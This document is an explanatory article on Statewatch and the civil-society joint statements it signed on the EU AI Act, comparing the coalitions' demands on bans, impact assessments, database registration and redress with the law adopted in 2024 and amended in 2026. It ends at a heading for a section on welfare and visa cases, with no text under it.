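# Statewatch and the joint civil-society statements on a rights-based EU AI Act

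## Who is Statewatch, and which joint statements on the AI Act did it sign?

Statewatch is a small London organisation that monitors European policing and migration policy. Between January 2021 and September 2023, it signed eight joint statements by civil-society coalitions on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In the statements, which a few organisations drafted and many signed, the coalitions asked lawmakers to build the law around fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, led or joined most of these coalitions. Statewatch also belonged to the coalition that criticised the finished law in March 2024.

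### Statewatch and EDRi

Statewatch began with a meeting in Strasbourg in autumn 1990, as Tony Bunyan recounted in its announcement of his retirement as director. Claudia Roth, then leader of the Green Group in the European Parliament, had invited a handful of people to discuss where Europe was heading. Bunyan, who had spent the 1980s running police-monitoring units for local government, travelled from London with Ann Singleton. Back in London he called some friends together, and in March 1991 they launched a printed bulletin to monitor civil liberties and "the emerging European state". Statewatch is now a UK charity funded by grants from trusts and private donations. On its website, it describes its mission as monitoring, analysing and exposing state activity that threatens civil liberties, human rights and democratic standards.

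Statewatch's staff try to obtain official papers while governments are still negotiating over them, and then publish them. In the 1990s, outsiders could rarely read the documents that EU interior and justice ministers were discussing. Bunyan went to their Council meetings as a journalist, by his account every one from 1992 to 2004, because he knew no other way to get the documents in time. He passed them to reporters, members of parliament and campaigners. Statewatch also won more openness by taking the Council to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. In EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2020), Statewatch's staff counted this work among their main achievements, and added that the EU still published too little about its closed legislative negotiations, which the AI Act would later go through as well.

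Privacy and civil-rights groups founded EDRi in June 2002, according to EDRi (2010), and the network now has more than 50 NGOs. EDRi's *Our Network* lists Statewatch as a full member, which it already was in September 2020, before the first of the statements. Full members vote at EDRi's general assembly and have an equal voice in its political positions, so Statewatch had a formal say in the policy behind an EDRi text even when others wrote it.

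### The 2021 proposal and its path into law

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that goods meet legal requirements before selling them, usually by following technical standards. The purpose was partly economic. Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) pointed out in *A clear and present danger*, a Statewatch report on AI in migration control, that the Commission wanted people to trust AI so that companies would develop and sell more of it, and they wrote that rights protections became "a vehicle for economic gain".

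The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission proposed to ban four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The last ban had wide exceptions.
- **High risk.** The law would allow these systems but attach duties to them. Most appear in a list, Annex III, of uses in areas such as policing, border control, education, employment and welfare.
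- **Limited risk.** People would have a right to know that they were dealing with a chatbot, for example, or that a system was reading their emotions.
- **Everything else.** The proposal added no binding duties.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers would have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Deployers, called "users" in the 2021 texts, are those who use the system in their work, and they had far fewer duties. A police force or an asylum office would mainly have to follow the provider's instructions, enter relevant data and report serious problems. This was a large gap for an organisation like Statewatch, which studies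 the conduct of such authorities.

A Commission proposal becomes law only when Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on one text. Each first settles its own position, and the Council did so in December 2022. EDRi complained in *Remote biometric identification* (2023) that ministers had weakened the proposed biometric ban. The legal journal eucrim, in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the Council's changes as giving police more flexibility and protecting the confidentiality of their operational data. According to a summary by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Parliament had instead voted by the summer of 2023 for longer lists of bans and high-risk uses.

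Negotiators from the two sides then met the Commission in trilogues, which are closed talks on the final wording. They reached a deal late on Friday 8 December 2023, after what Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described as a three-day marathon. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024.

### Who signed what

Of the twelve joint texts below, nine carry Statewatch's name.

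| Date | Drafters or coordinators | Signatories | Subject | Statewatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2021 | EDRi | 61 | "Red lines" for the coming proposal | Signed |
| 30 November 2021 | EDRi and nine others | 115 at first, more later | Nine goals for the whole Act | Signed |
| 1 March 2022 | Fair Trials, EDRi | 45 | Predictive policing | Signed |
| December 2022 | Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Refugee Law Lab | 163 organisations, 29 individuals | People on the move | Signed |
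| April 2023 | EDRi and thirteen others | 76 | Parliament's vote | Absent |
| July 2023 | EDRi and twelve others | 150 | Trilogues | Signed |
| 7 September 2023 | EDRi, Access Now, BEUC | 118 | Loophole in the high-risk rules | Signed |
| September 2023 | EDRi | 115, including individuals | Police technology | Signed |
| 28 September 2023 | Liberties, European Civic Forum, ECNL | More than 60 | Rule of law | Signed |
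| 29 November 2023 | Not stated | 15 | Letter to the Council | Absent |
| 8 December 2023 | Not stated | 70 organisations, 34 individuals | Police AI in the last trilogue | Absent |
| 13 March 2024 | #ProtectNotSurveil coalition | 15 organisations, 3 individuals | Migrants in the final law | Coalition member |

The first statement was EDRi's letter of January 2021 to the commissioners who were preparing the proposal. The letter listed Statewatch among fourteen EDRi members, and Statewatch reprinted it in *Artificial intelligence* (2021). Two later statements each covered one subject close to Statewatch's work. Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, coordinated the earlier one with EDRi, and Statewatch published it as *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*. The other, *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* (the misspelling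 is in Statewatch's headline), appeared as members of Parliament prepared to vote on their position.

The statements became more frequent once the trilogues had begun. In July 2023 Statewatch published the general statement, with a note that the secrecy of the talks made it harder for civil-society organisations to be heard. It signed three more texts that September. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* came out a week before negotiators turned to the bans.

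The other two September texts brought in different allies. Parliament and the Council had both rewritten Article 6 so that a developer could decide for itself whether its system counted as high-risk. EDRi, Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC objected in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). The signatories listed in Statewatch's *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights* include Swedish pensioners' associations and an asthma and allergy association, which are unusual allies for a group that monitors the police. Three networks that work on civil liberties and the position of NGOs coordinated the letter on the rule of law, according to European Civic Forum's *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023). EDRi signed that letter but did not coordinate it, and Statewatch published the full text.

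Statewatch is not listed as a signatory of Amnesty International's *European Parliament: Make sure the AI act protects peoples' rights!*, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) or EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). There is little reason to think it disagreed with them. EDRi signed all three. Most of the demands in the Amnesty statement, from April 2023, reappeared in the July statement, often word for word, and Statewatch signed that one. The fifteen organisations that wrote to the Council in November referred readers to two earlier statements, both signed by Statewatch, for their full demands. The EDRi letter went out in December, when the last negotiation was already dragging on, which left little time to collect signatures.

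Statewatch had a different role in the March 2024 statement, *A dangerous precedent* (#ProtectNotSurveil, 2024). It appears there as a member of #ProtectNotSurveil, a standing coalition that had campaigned since February 2023 on the use of AI against migrants and racialised people.

### The statement of 30 November 2021

The text of November 2021 is the broadest of the series, and later ones draw on it. Ten organisations drafted it: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, PICUM (a network for the rights of undocumented migrants) and ANEC (which speaks for consumers in standard-setting). Statewatch was not one of them. It signed, and published the full text in *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. The nine goals, in short:

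1. Risk categories that lawmakers can update, including the list of bans.
2. Bans on all AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights.
3. Duties for deployers, above all an assessment of the effects on people's rights before use.
4. A public register of where, by whom and for what purpose high-risk systems are in use.
5. Rights to an explanation and to a remedy for people whom AI systems affect.
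6. Accessibility for persons with disabilities, whatever a system's level of risk.
7. Public information on the resources that AI systems consume and the greenhouse gases they cause.
8. Technical standards that settle technical questions only.
9. A law that works for everyone, with no exemption for the EU's large migration and police databases and with enough staff to enforce it.

Several of these goals conflict with the proposal's product-safety design. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list, but only under eight fixed headings, and the proposal contained no procedure for adding a ban. The signatories argued that risk depends on where and how people use a system, so nobody can fully determine it in advance. They also objected that the European standards bodies, which they called opaque and dominated by industry, would decide political questions such as how much bias to tolerate.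 They cited the Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 full-time enforcement posts per member state.

The number of signatories varies between copies of the statement. The body of the text gives 114. Statewatch's introduction gives 115, which matches the number of names on its list and the figure in the European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) attributes the statement to "EDRi and 119" others, or 120 in total, but lists 124 names. The April 2023 statement gives 123. None of the organisations explained the differences, but late signatures probably account for most of them. EDRi's list has all the names on Statewatch's and nine more, including Human Rights Watch and Privacy Network, and the last of the nine comes at the end, out of alphabetical order. There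 are smaller errors throughout the series of statements. For instance, the July 2023 list includes the German association D64 twice.

In a footnote to this statement, the drafters described the text as the "baseline agreement" among the signatories, some of whom held positions "more specific and extensive" than those in it, and added that the statement did not restrict those positions. Statewatch's signature therefore shows the least it wanted from the law. Its own publications are a better guide to what it wanted beyond that.

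### What Statewatch contributed besides its signature

On 29 November 2021, the day before the joint statement, Statewatch published two restricted Council papers with its article *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement*. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, wrote both. In the first, a progress report, it told the other governments that "other actors, acting on behalf of law enforcement authorities" could also use live biometric identification in public places, and that the draft now allowed it for more purposes. The second, a compromise text that national delegations received that same day, added the words "or on their behalf" to the article on police use.

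The next day Statewatch told its readers that interior ministries wanted private companies to be able to run such systems for the police. The passages it quoted mention only "other actors", so the reference to private companies is Statewatch's interpretation. It is a reasonable one, since a contractor is the obvious example of someone who acts on behalf of the police. However, the new wording brings contractors under the ban as well as its exceptions. The trade publication Biometric Update relayed the finding in *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU* (2021). The timing was useful for the campaign, because the signatories were asking for a ban that bound everyone, including private companies, and the finding was evidence that governments were working in the opposite direction. In April 2022 Statewatch also reported on a French proposal in *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of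 artificial intelligence*.

Its second contribution was research. In May 2022, a week before Parliament's deadline for amendments, Statewatch announced the findings of Kilpatrick and Jones in *EU has spent over €340 million on border AI technology*. They had reviewed the EU's research programmes since 2007 and identified 51 projects on AI for asylum, immigration and border control, which received €341 million in total. Private companies received €163 million of this, more than any other type of institution, and the main recipients included the arms and security firms Indra, Leonardo and Israel Aerospace Industries. The total covers only research grants, not what governments paid for equipment already in use, and many of the projects may never have produced a working system. Still, the campaign could point out, with figures, that the EU was paying to develop technology the Commission was drafting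 rules for.

Kilpatrick and Jones wrote the report to accompany a set of amendments on migration, which Statewatch helped draft with EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Migration and Technology Monitor. In November 2021 the signatories had asked lawmakers only to add migration forecasts to the high-risk list. The May 2022 report called for a ban wherever authorities use such forecasts to stop people from moving, and for border surveillance to be added to the high-risk list. Both demands reappear in the December 2022 statement, the ban in nearly the same words, and 163 organisations signed it. Statewatch is number 147 on the list of signatories and is not among the statement's four drafters, so the list alone understates its share in the migration demands. The size of that share is harder to determine, because the five organisations that worked on the amendments did not record who wrote what.

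## Which uses of AI did the signatories want banned, and which did the law ban?

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the prohibited practices, covers most of the uses the signatories wanted banned, but usually only in part. The ban on social scoring came closest to what they wanted. The Act does not ban the identification of people from recordings, crime forecasts for whole areas, or the profiling and forecasting of migrants.

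The table compares the Commission's 2021 draft with the signatories' demands and the text the EU adopted in 2024, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Most of the demands come from the November 2021 statement, which Statewatch published in full. In March 2022 the signatories specified that a ban on predictive policing should cover places as well as people, and in December 2022 they added migration forecasts to the uses they wanted banned.

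| Use of AI | 2021 draft | Demand | Article 5 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live remote biometric identification | Ban on police use in public places, with wide exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban on police use in public places, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | No ban | Same ban as for live use | No ban |
| Predicting crime by person | No ban | Ban | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
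| Predicting crime by place | No ban | Ban | No ban |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban in public places, and everywhere for protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, beliefs and a few other traits |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Extend to private companies | Ban for everyone |
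| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm | Drop the harm condition | More techniques, but the harm must be "significant" |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban for age and disability | Cover every sensitive or protected characteristic | Adds social or economic situation |
| Risk profiling of migrants | No ban | Ban | No ban |
| Forecasts used to stop migration | No ban | Ban | No ban |

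### The case for bans and the case for exceptions

The Commission relied on safeguards, such as checks on data and human oversight, for most risky systems. The signatories thought safeguards could not make some uses acceptable. In their December 2022 statement on migration, which Statewatch published, they wrote that certain risks "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". EDRi, Fair Trials and five other organisations took the same position on predictive policing. EDRi's *Prohibit predictive policing and profiling AI systems in law enforcement*, a paper in which they proposed amendments, says that "no number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition", would protect people.

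The signatories set out their reasons most fully in the March 2022 statement, also on Statewatch's website. They argued that police records reflect past discrimination because officers have watched, stopped and arrested racialised people more than others. A system built on those records directs officers to the same people and neighbourhoods, and the resulting stops and arrests add to the records. The signatories considered this bias so ingrained that every such system would reinforce it. They also argued that police who act on a prediction treat people as criminals before they have done anything, which undermines the presumption of innocence. They added that people can hardly challenge a score when the method is a trade secret or too complex to explain.

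Some of these arguments support a ban better than others. Disclosure rules could deal with much of the secrecy without a ban. Whether every predictive system discriminates is an empirical question, and the statement cites case studies but contains no measurements. The presumption of innocence is the strongest ground for a ban because it does not depend on how accurate or unbiased a system is, but it applies much better to a score for a named person than to a forecast for a district.

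Spain, which then chaired the Council, set out the governments' position in a restricted note of 24 November 2023 to prepare the other governments for the last trilogue (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Spain argued that police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work", and reported that member states had very little flexibility on bans. Parliament had added five bans: biometric categorisation, predictive policing, emotion recognition, identification from recordings, and the mass collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV. Spain proposed accepting the last of these in full and three others in narrow form, and treating the remaining uses as high-risk. The final Article 5 follows that proposal closely.

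### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The signatories wanted to ban everyone, including police and companies, from using it in public places, whether live or on recordings. They also wanted to stop providers from selling systems that buyers would foreseeably use in this way. In their view, the draft's exceptions undermined the requirement in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights that any limit on rights be necessary and proportionate. Parliament removed all of these exceptions from its version.

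The governments got exceptions back. Under the final text, police may use live identification in public places where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
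- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Restricting facial recognition to a narrow purpose, such as finding an abducted child, does not limit whom the police scan, because a camera can pick out the child only by comparing the faces of everyone who passes it. The case for exceptions still persuades many people because such a purpose is hard to object to.

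Under the exceptions, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and only within limits of time and place. They need a fundamental rights impact assessment and prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete all data and results. No authority may base a decision that harms someone legally solely on the system's output. A country must pass its own rules before its police can use the exceptions, and those rules may be stricter than the EU law.

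The ban on live identification applies only to policing. It covers contractors who work for the police, as did the draft that Statewatch revealed in 2021. It does not cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, although EU data protection law still restricts what the shop may do with their faces. Selling live identification systems also remains legal, because the ban covers only their use. The first seven bans in Article 5 cover sale as well as use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

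Lawmakers counted identification after a short delay as live, so that police could not get around the ban on live identification by waiting a few minutes. Identification after a longer delay counts as "post" identification, which the law permits as a high-risk use. Police who may not identify demonstrators live could therefore search the footage the next day, subject to the duties for high-risk systems. The signatories had asked for one rule covering both practices because they considered them equally harmful.

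Article 5 contains one related ban that was not on the signatories' November 2021 list. It prohibits building or expanding facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or CCTV.

### Predictive policing: two tools compared

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban does not apply to tools that help an officer assess a person's part in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it.

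Suppose a police force buys two tools. The first scores every adult in a city on how likely they are to offend, using their age, address, employment and debts. The second uses records of past burglaries to forecast the number in each district next week.

| | Did the signatories want to ban it? | Does Article 5 ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for individuals from profiling alone | Yes | Yes |
| Burglary forecasts by district | Yes | No |

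The ban does not cover the second tool because it does not assess any particular person. The signatories wanted to ban forecasts about places too, because they affect the people who live there. More patrols can mean more stops and searches, even of residents the police hold no information about. The signatories' argument about biased data is weaker for burglary than for drug possession, because victims report most burglaries themselves, while police find drugs mainly where they search for them.

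The maker of the first tool could also avoid the ban by changing the tool to combine profiling with other evidence, because the ban covers only systems based "solely" on profiling. Article 5 does not specify how much other evidence is enough, so courts and regulators will have to decide.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Emotion recognition systems infer people's feelings or intentions from their faces, voices or movements. The 2021 draft set transparency rules for them and listed their use by police and migration authorities as high-risk, but did not ban them. The signatories called the technology pseudo-scientific and asked for a complete ban. They were especially worried about AI "lie detectors" at borders, which could automate prejudice about what a suspicious person looks like. According to the September 2023 statement published by Statewatch, Parliament's version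 of the ban covered only certain sectors, including law enforcement. The final law bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not apply to police or border guards.

Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their bodily features. The signatories wanted to ban it in public places, and to ban categorisation by protected characteristics or gender identity everywhere. They also wanted to ban what they called AI physiognomy, which supposedly reads personality, character or beliefs from the body. Article 5 bans using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political or religious views, philosophical convictions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender identity, disability and personality are not on that list. The ban also excludes the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired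 biometric datasets and, in rather unclear wording, the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The explanatory Recital 30 gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example of what is exempt.

The coalition behind the demands inaccurately described the bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis from April 2024 with contributors from nine organisations, states that both "are prohibited in the workplace and in education settings", but still allowed for police and migration authorities. Only the ban on emotion recognition is limited to those settings. The ban on categorisation applies in every setting, but it covers only a list of traits and has an exception for datasets and policing. For example, an asylum office may not use a system that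 infers religion or sexual orientation from applicants' faces to check their accounts of persecution. The error was not caused by a late change to the law, because Spain's note of November 2023 already applied the workplace and education limit to emotion recognition alone.

In September 2023 the signatories also asked for a ban on systems that automatically detect certain behaviour in public places. The proposal had strong support among members of Parliament, but Parliament's text did not include it, and neither does Article 5.

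### Social scoring, manipulation and vulnerability

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personality and then treating them worse because of the rating. The signatories wanted the ban to cover the kinds of social profiling already common in Europe, many of them carried out by private companies. Lawmakers removed the draft's limit to public authorities and its references to "trustworthiness" and a "single score". They kept the condition that the rating take place "over a certain period of time", which the signatories had wanted to delete. A score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Ordinary credit scoring will usually fall outside the ban and count as high-risk instead.

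The result on manipulation was mixed. The signatories objected to banning manipulative AI only when it causes harm because, in their view, distorting people's choices already harms their autonomy. Lawmakers kept a harm condition and required the harm to be significant. However, it no longer has to be physical or psychological, so a serious financial loss could count. They also extended the ban beyond subliminal techniques to deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones.

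The signatories' list of vulnerabilities included gender, ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and migration status. Lawmakers added only a "specific social or economic situation" to the existing grounds of age and disability. The added wording might protect a migrant without papers or money, but it does not cover race or gender as such.

### Migration

The signatories' migration demands failed before the trilogues began, earlier than their other demands. Spain's list of the bans that Parliament had added includes no ban on risk profiling of migrants or on migration forecasts.

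The signatories argued that authorities could use forecasts of "irregular migration" to stop people before they reach the EU, often with the help of third countries that guard its borders. People would then be unable to claim asylum, or guards might return them to places where they face persecution. The signatories objected to risk profiling because it judges people by factors outside their control, such as where they come from. They also wanted to ban facial recognition at borders and around detention centres, where it could deter people from seeking asylum.

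Some of the general bans, such as the one on biometric categorisation, apply to migration authorities, but they do not cover the main practices the signatories described. The ban on predicting crime could cover a border system that profiles travellers as future offenders, but not one that predicts whether an asylum claim will fail. The ban on live identification concerns law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The Act defines law enforcement by reference to crime and public security, and recital 19 excludes border control from the meaning of a publicly accessible space. Lawmakers also did not agree to stop European companies from exporting banned systems, as the signatories had asked in September 2023. Amnesty International counted this among the law's failures. It also affects migration policy, because a non-EU country that guards Europe's borders could buy such systems from European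 firms.

### How can the EU add a ban?

In 2021 the signatories asked for criteria for unacceptable risk and a procedure for adding new bans, so that the law could keep up with technology. They wanted the procedure the Commission would use to update the high-risk list, in which the Commission adopts the change itself and Parliament or the Council can block it. Lawmakers did not extend that procedure to Article 5, which contains the bans. The Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of bans needs changing, but adding one requires new legislation.

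There is a reasonable argument for this, since a ban can put a company out of business and the signatories themselves wanted elected lawmakers rather than standards bodies to decide political questions. However, their proposal would have left Parliament and the Council with a veto.

The first additions to the list of banned uses came in 2026, after worldwide outrage over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, had not included a ban on nudification apps. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced one in March 2026, and Parliament put forward an equivalent at the same time. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported the political agreement in May. Lawmakers adopted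 the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

The new provisions cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Providers may not sell systems intended to produce this material, or systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. A general image generator with adequate filters therefore remains legal. In policing and migration, by contrast, the signatories had argued that no safeguard would be enough. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the amendment left the eight original bans unchanged.

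### Guidelines and enforcement

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that authorities have to assess each case individually.

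According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission interpreted the bans broadly on several points in its guidelines. The bans apply to general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, and a provider should not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be used, in a prohibited way. The national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so a company that sells facial recognition to both police and intelligence services must comply with the Act.

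National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action and that countries were dividing enforcement among many bodies. Under an Irish draft law, for instance, the Workplace Relations Commission would enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work, and the central bank would handle prohibited practices in financial services.

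The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing more of the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No Article 5 case appears to have become public by early December 2026, although authorities may be investigating without having said so.

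## What did they ask for on impact assessments, transparency and redress, and what did they get?

The AI Act includes most of what the signatories asked for on impact assessments, transparency and redress, but usually in a narrower form. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt from most of the public transparency requirements.

In the November 2021 statement published by Statewatch, the signatories criticised the Commission's draft for giving deployers so few duties, since much of the harm depends on how they use a system. The same fraud score can lead to a phone call in one city and stopped payments in another. The draft also gave the people affected no individual rights or remedies, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes.

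### Fundamental rights impact assessments

In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the deployer of a high-risk system sets out in writing, before first using it, how the system may harm people's rights. In 2021 the signatories wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to make an assessment that also covered accessibility, the environment and the broader public interest. In the July 2023 statement, also on Statewatch's website, they also wanted deployers to publish the assessment and involve civil society and affected people in it.

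The duty that lawmakers adopted, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 27*, applies to fewer deployers. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A private company that ranks job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

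The assessment must set out:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one carried out by the provider, which rather weakens the idea that deployers should examine their own use.

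Deployers have no duty to consult anyone. According to the April 2024 analysis published by Amnesty International, negotiators removed a requirement to involve outside groups late in the negotiations, and Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve them. The coalition also objected that deployers have to list risks and plan for harm, but don't have to decide whether the risks are acceptable or prevent the harm. This is a fair description of Article 27, although human oversight is partly a preventive measure, and equality and data protection law still apply to a deployer that discovers discrimination. But the regulator does not have to approve the assessment, and a deployer that finds serious risks may still use the system.

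### Registration and the closed section of the database

Under the 2021 draft, only providers would enter information in the EU database, so it would not have shown the public who was using a system. The signatories asked deployers to register every use, with its purpose, the people affected and the results of the FRIA. By July 2023 they wanted this for all AI systems in the public sphere, high-risk or not.

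Lawmakers accepted the idea for the public sector. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers have to register their systems, and public authorities and those acting for them have to register their use of them. These deployers also have to enter summaries of the FRIA and of any data protection impact assessment, an older assessment required by EU privacy law. Private deployers do not register, so although a bank has to make a FRIA for its credit scoring, its customers will not find a summary in the database.

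Article 71 opens the database to the public, except for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Those go into a closed section that only the Commission and the responsible national authorities can read. In July 2023, the signatories had asked lawmakers to avoid any such exemption.

The closed section also contains less information. Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* reprints the list of required data, with bold italics for everything that may be omitted for police and migration systems. Providers leave out the description of the data a system uses and its operating logic, and deployers leave out both summaries. A regulator with access to the closed section will therefore not find the FRIA there, though deployers should normally have sent it the results directly. The Act allows exemptions from this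 duty in exceptional cases, such as urgent reasons of public security.

Governments had wanted to keep police operations confidential. That is a good reason to withhold some technical details, but a much weaker reason to conceal that an asylum office uses a particular type of system.

The signatories asked for deployers to notify people affected by any high-risk system. Article 26(11), in the amended text by Osborne Clarke, largely requires this when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, the rules of the EU's police data protection directive apply instead, and these let countries delay or restrict the information. The notice only has to tell people that they are subject to the system, though the signatories also wanted it to include the purpose and a link to the database.

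### The filter in Article 6(3)

The loophole that the signatories criticised in September 2023 is a filter on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk, despite being on the list, if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed;
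- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

There is a sensible case for the filter, since software that sorts scanned benefit applications by date is part of a welfare process, but applying the full set of high-risk duties to it would be excessive. The filter also cannot exempt a system that profiles people, which always counts as high-risk.

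No authority has to agree before a provider applies the filter. The signatories warned in July 2023 that large companies would have an incentive to put their own systems in too low a risk category, and asked lawmakers to remove the filter. Lawmakers kept it, but a provider that uses it must document its assessment for regulators and register the system under Article 49(2). For police, migration and border systems, the registration again goes in the closed section, and the provider does not have to enter the condition it relied on or its reasons.

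### Explanations, complaints and collective action

In 2021 the signatories asked for an individual right not to be subject to AI systems that broke the Act or posed an unacceptable risk, and a right to an explanation of any decision taken with the help of AI. Lawmakers adopted only the second, in a limited form. Article 86 of the Act covers decisions based on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions.

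A deployer might argue that an official made the decision and that the score played little part. The signatories had wanted the right to explanation to cover every AI system within the Act's scope, which would have left fewer such disputes. BEUC, a consumer organisation that had called for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

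The signatories also demanded a right to complain, including for public-interest organisations. The Act lets such organisations complain to national authorities, although the coalition's April 2024 analysis said it did not. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain. A legal person is an organisation with its own legal status, such as a registered charity, and the complainant need not have suffered harm. The European Commission's *Recital 170* repeats the wording, and *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, draws the same conclusion. Statewatch could therefore complain in its own name. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise invites complaints about EU bodies, which include the border agency Frontex.

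The coalition was right that the Act, unlike EU data protection law, has no provision letting a person appoint an organisation to complain on their behalf. The right to complain is also weaker than the one the signatories proposed in 2021. They wanted a public-interest complaint to trigger an investigation, even where a system undermined fundamental rights without breaking the Act. Under Article 85, a complaint must concern an infringement of the Act, and the authority only has to take it into account in its work.

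Article 110 offers another route to redress, which the coalition's analysis does not mention. It adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, so an approved organisation can sue on behalf of a group of consumers for compensation or an order to stop an infringement. This could help customers of a bank or an insurer. It is unlikely to help people challenging a public authority's use of its official powers, because the directive covers businesses that harm consumers.

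The signatories did not get a separate right to an effective remedy. According to Recital 170, EU and national law already provide effective remedies. Those remedies may exist in law, but to use them a person first has to know that an AI system was involved and what it did, which makes the notice and the explanation important.

### Two cases: welfare claimants and visa applicants

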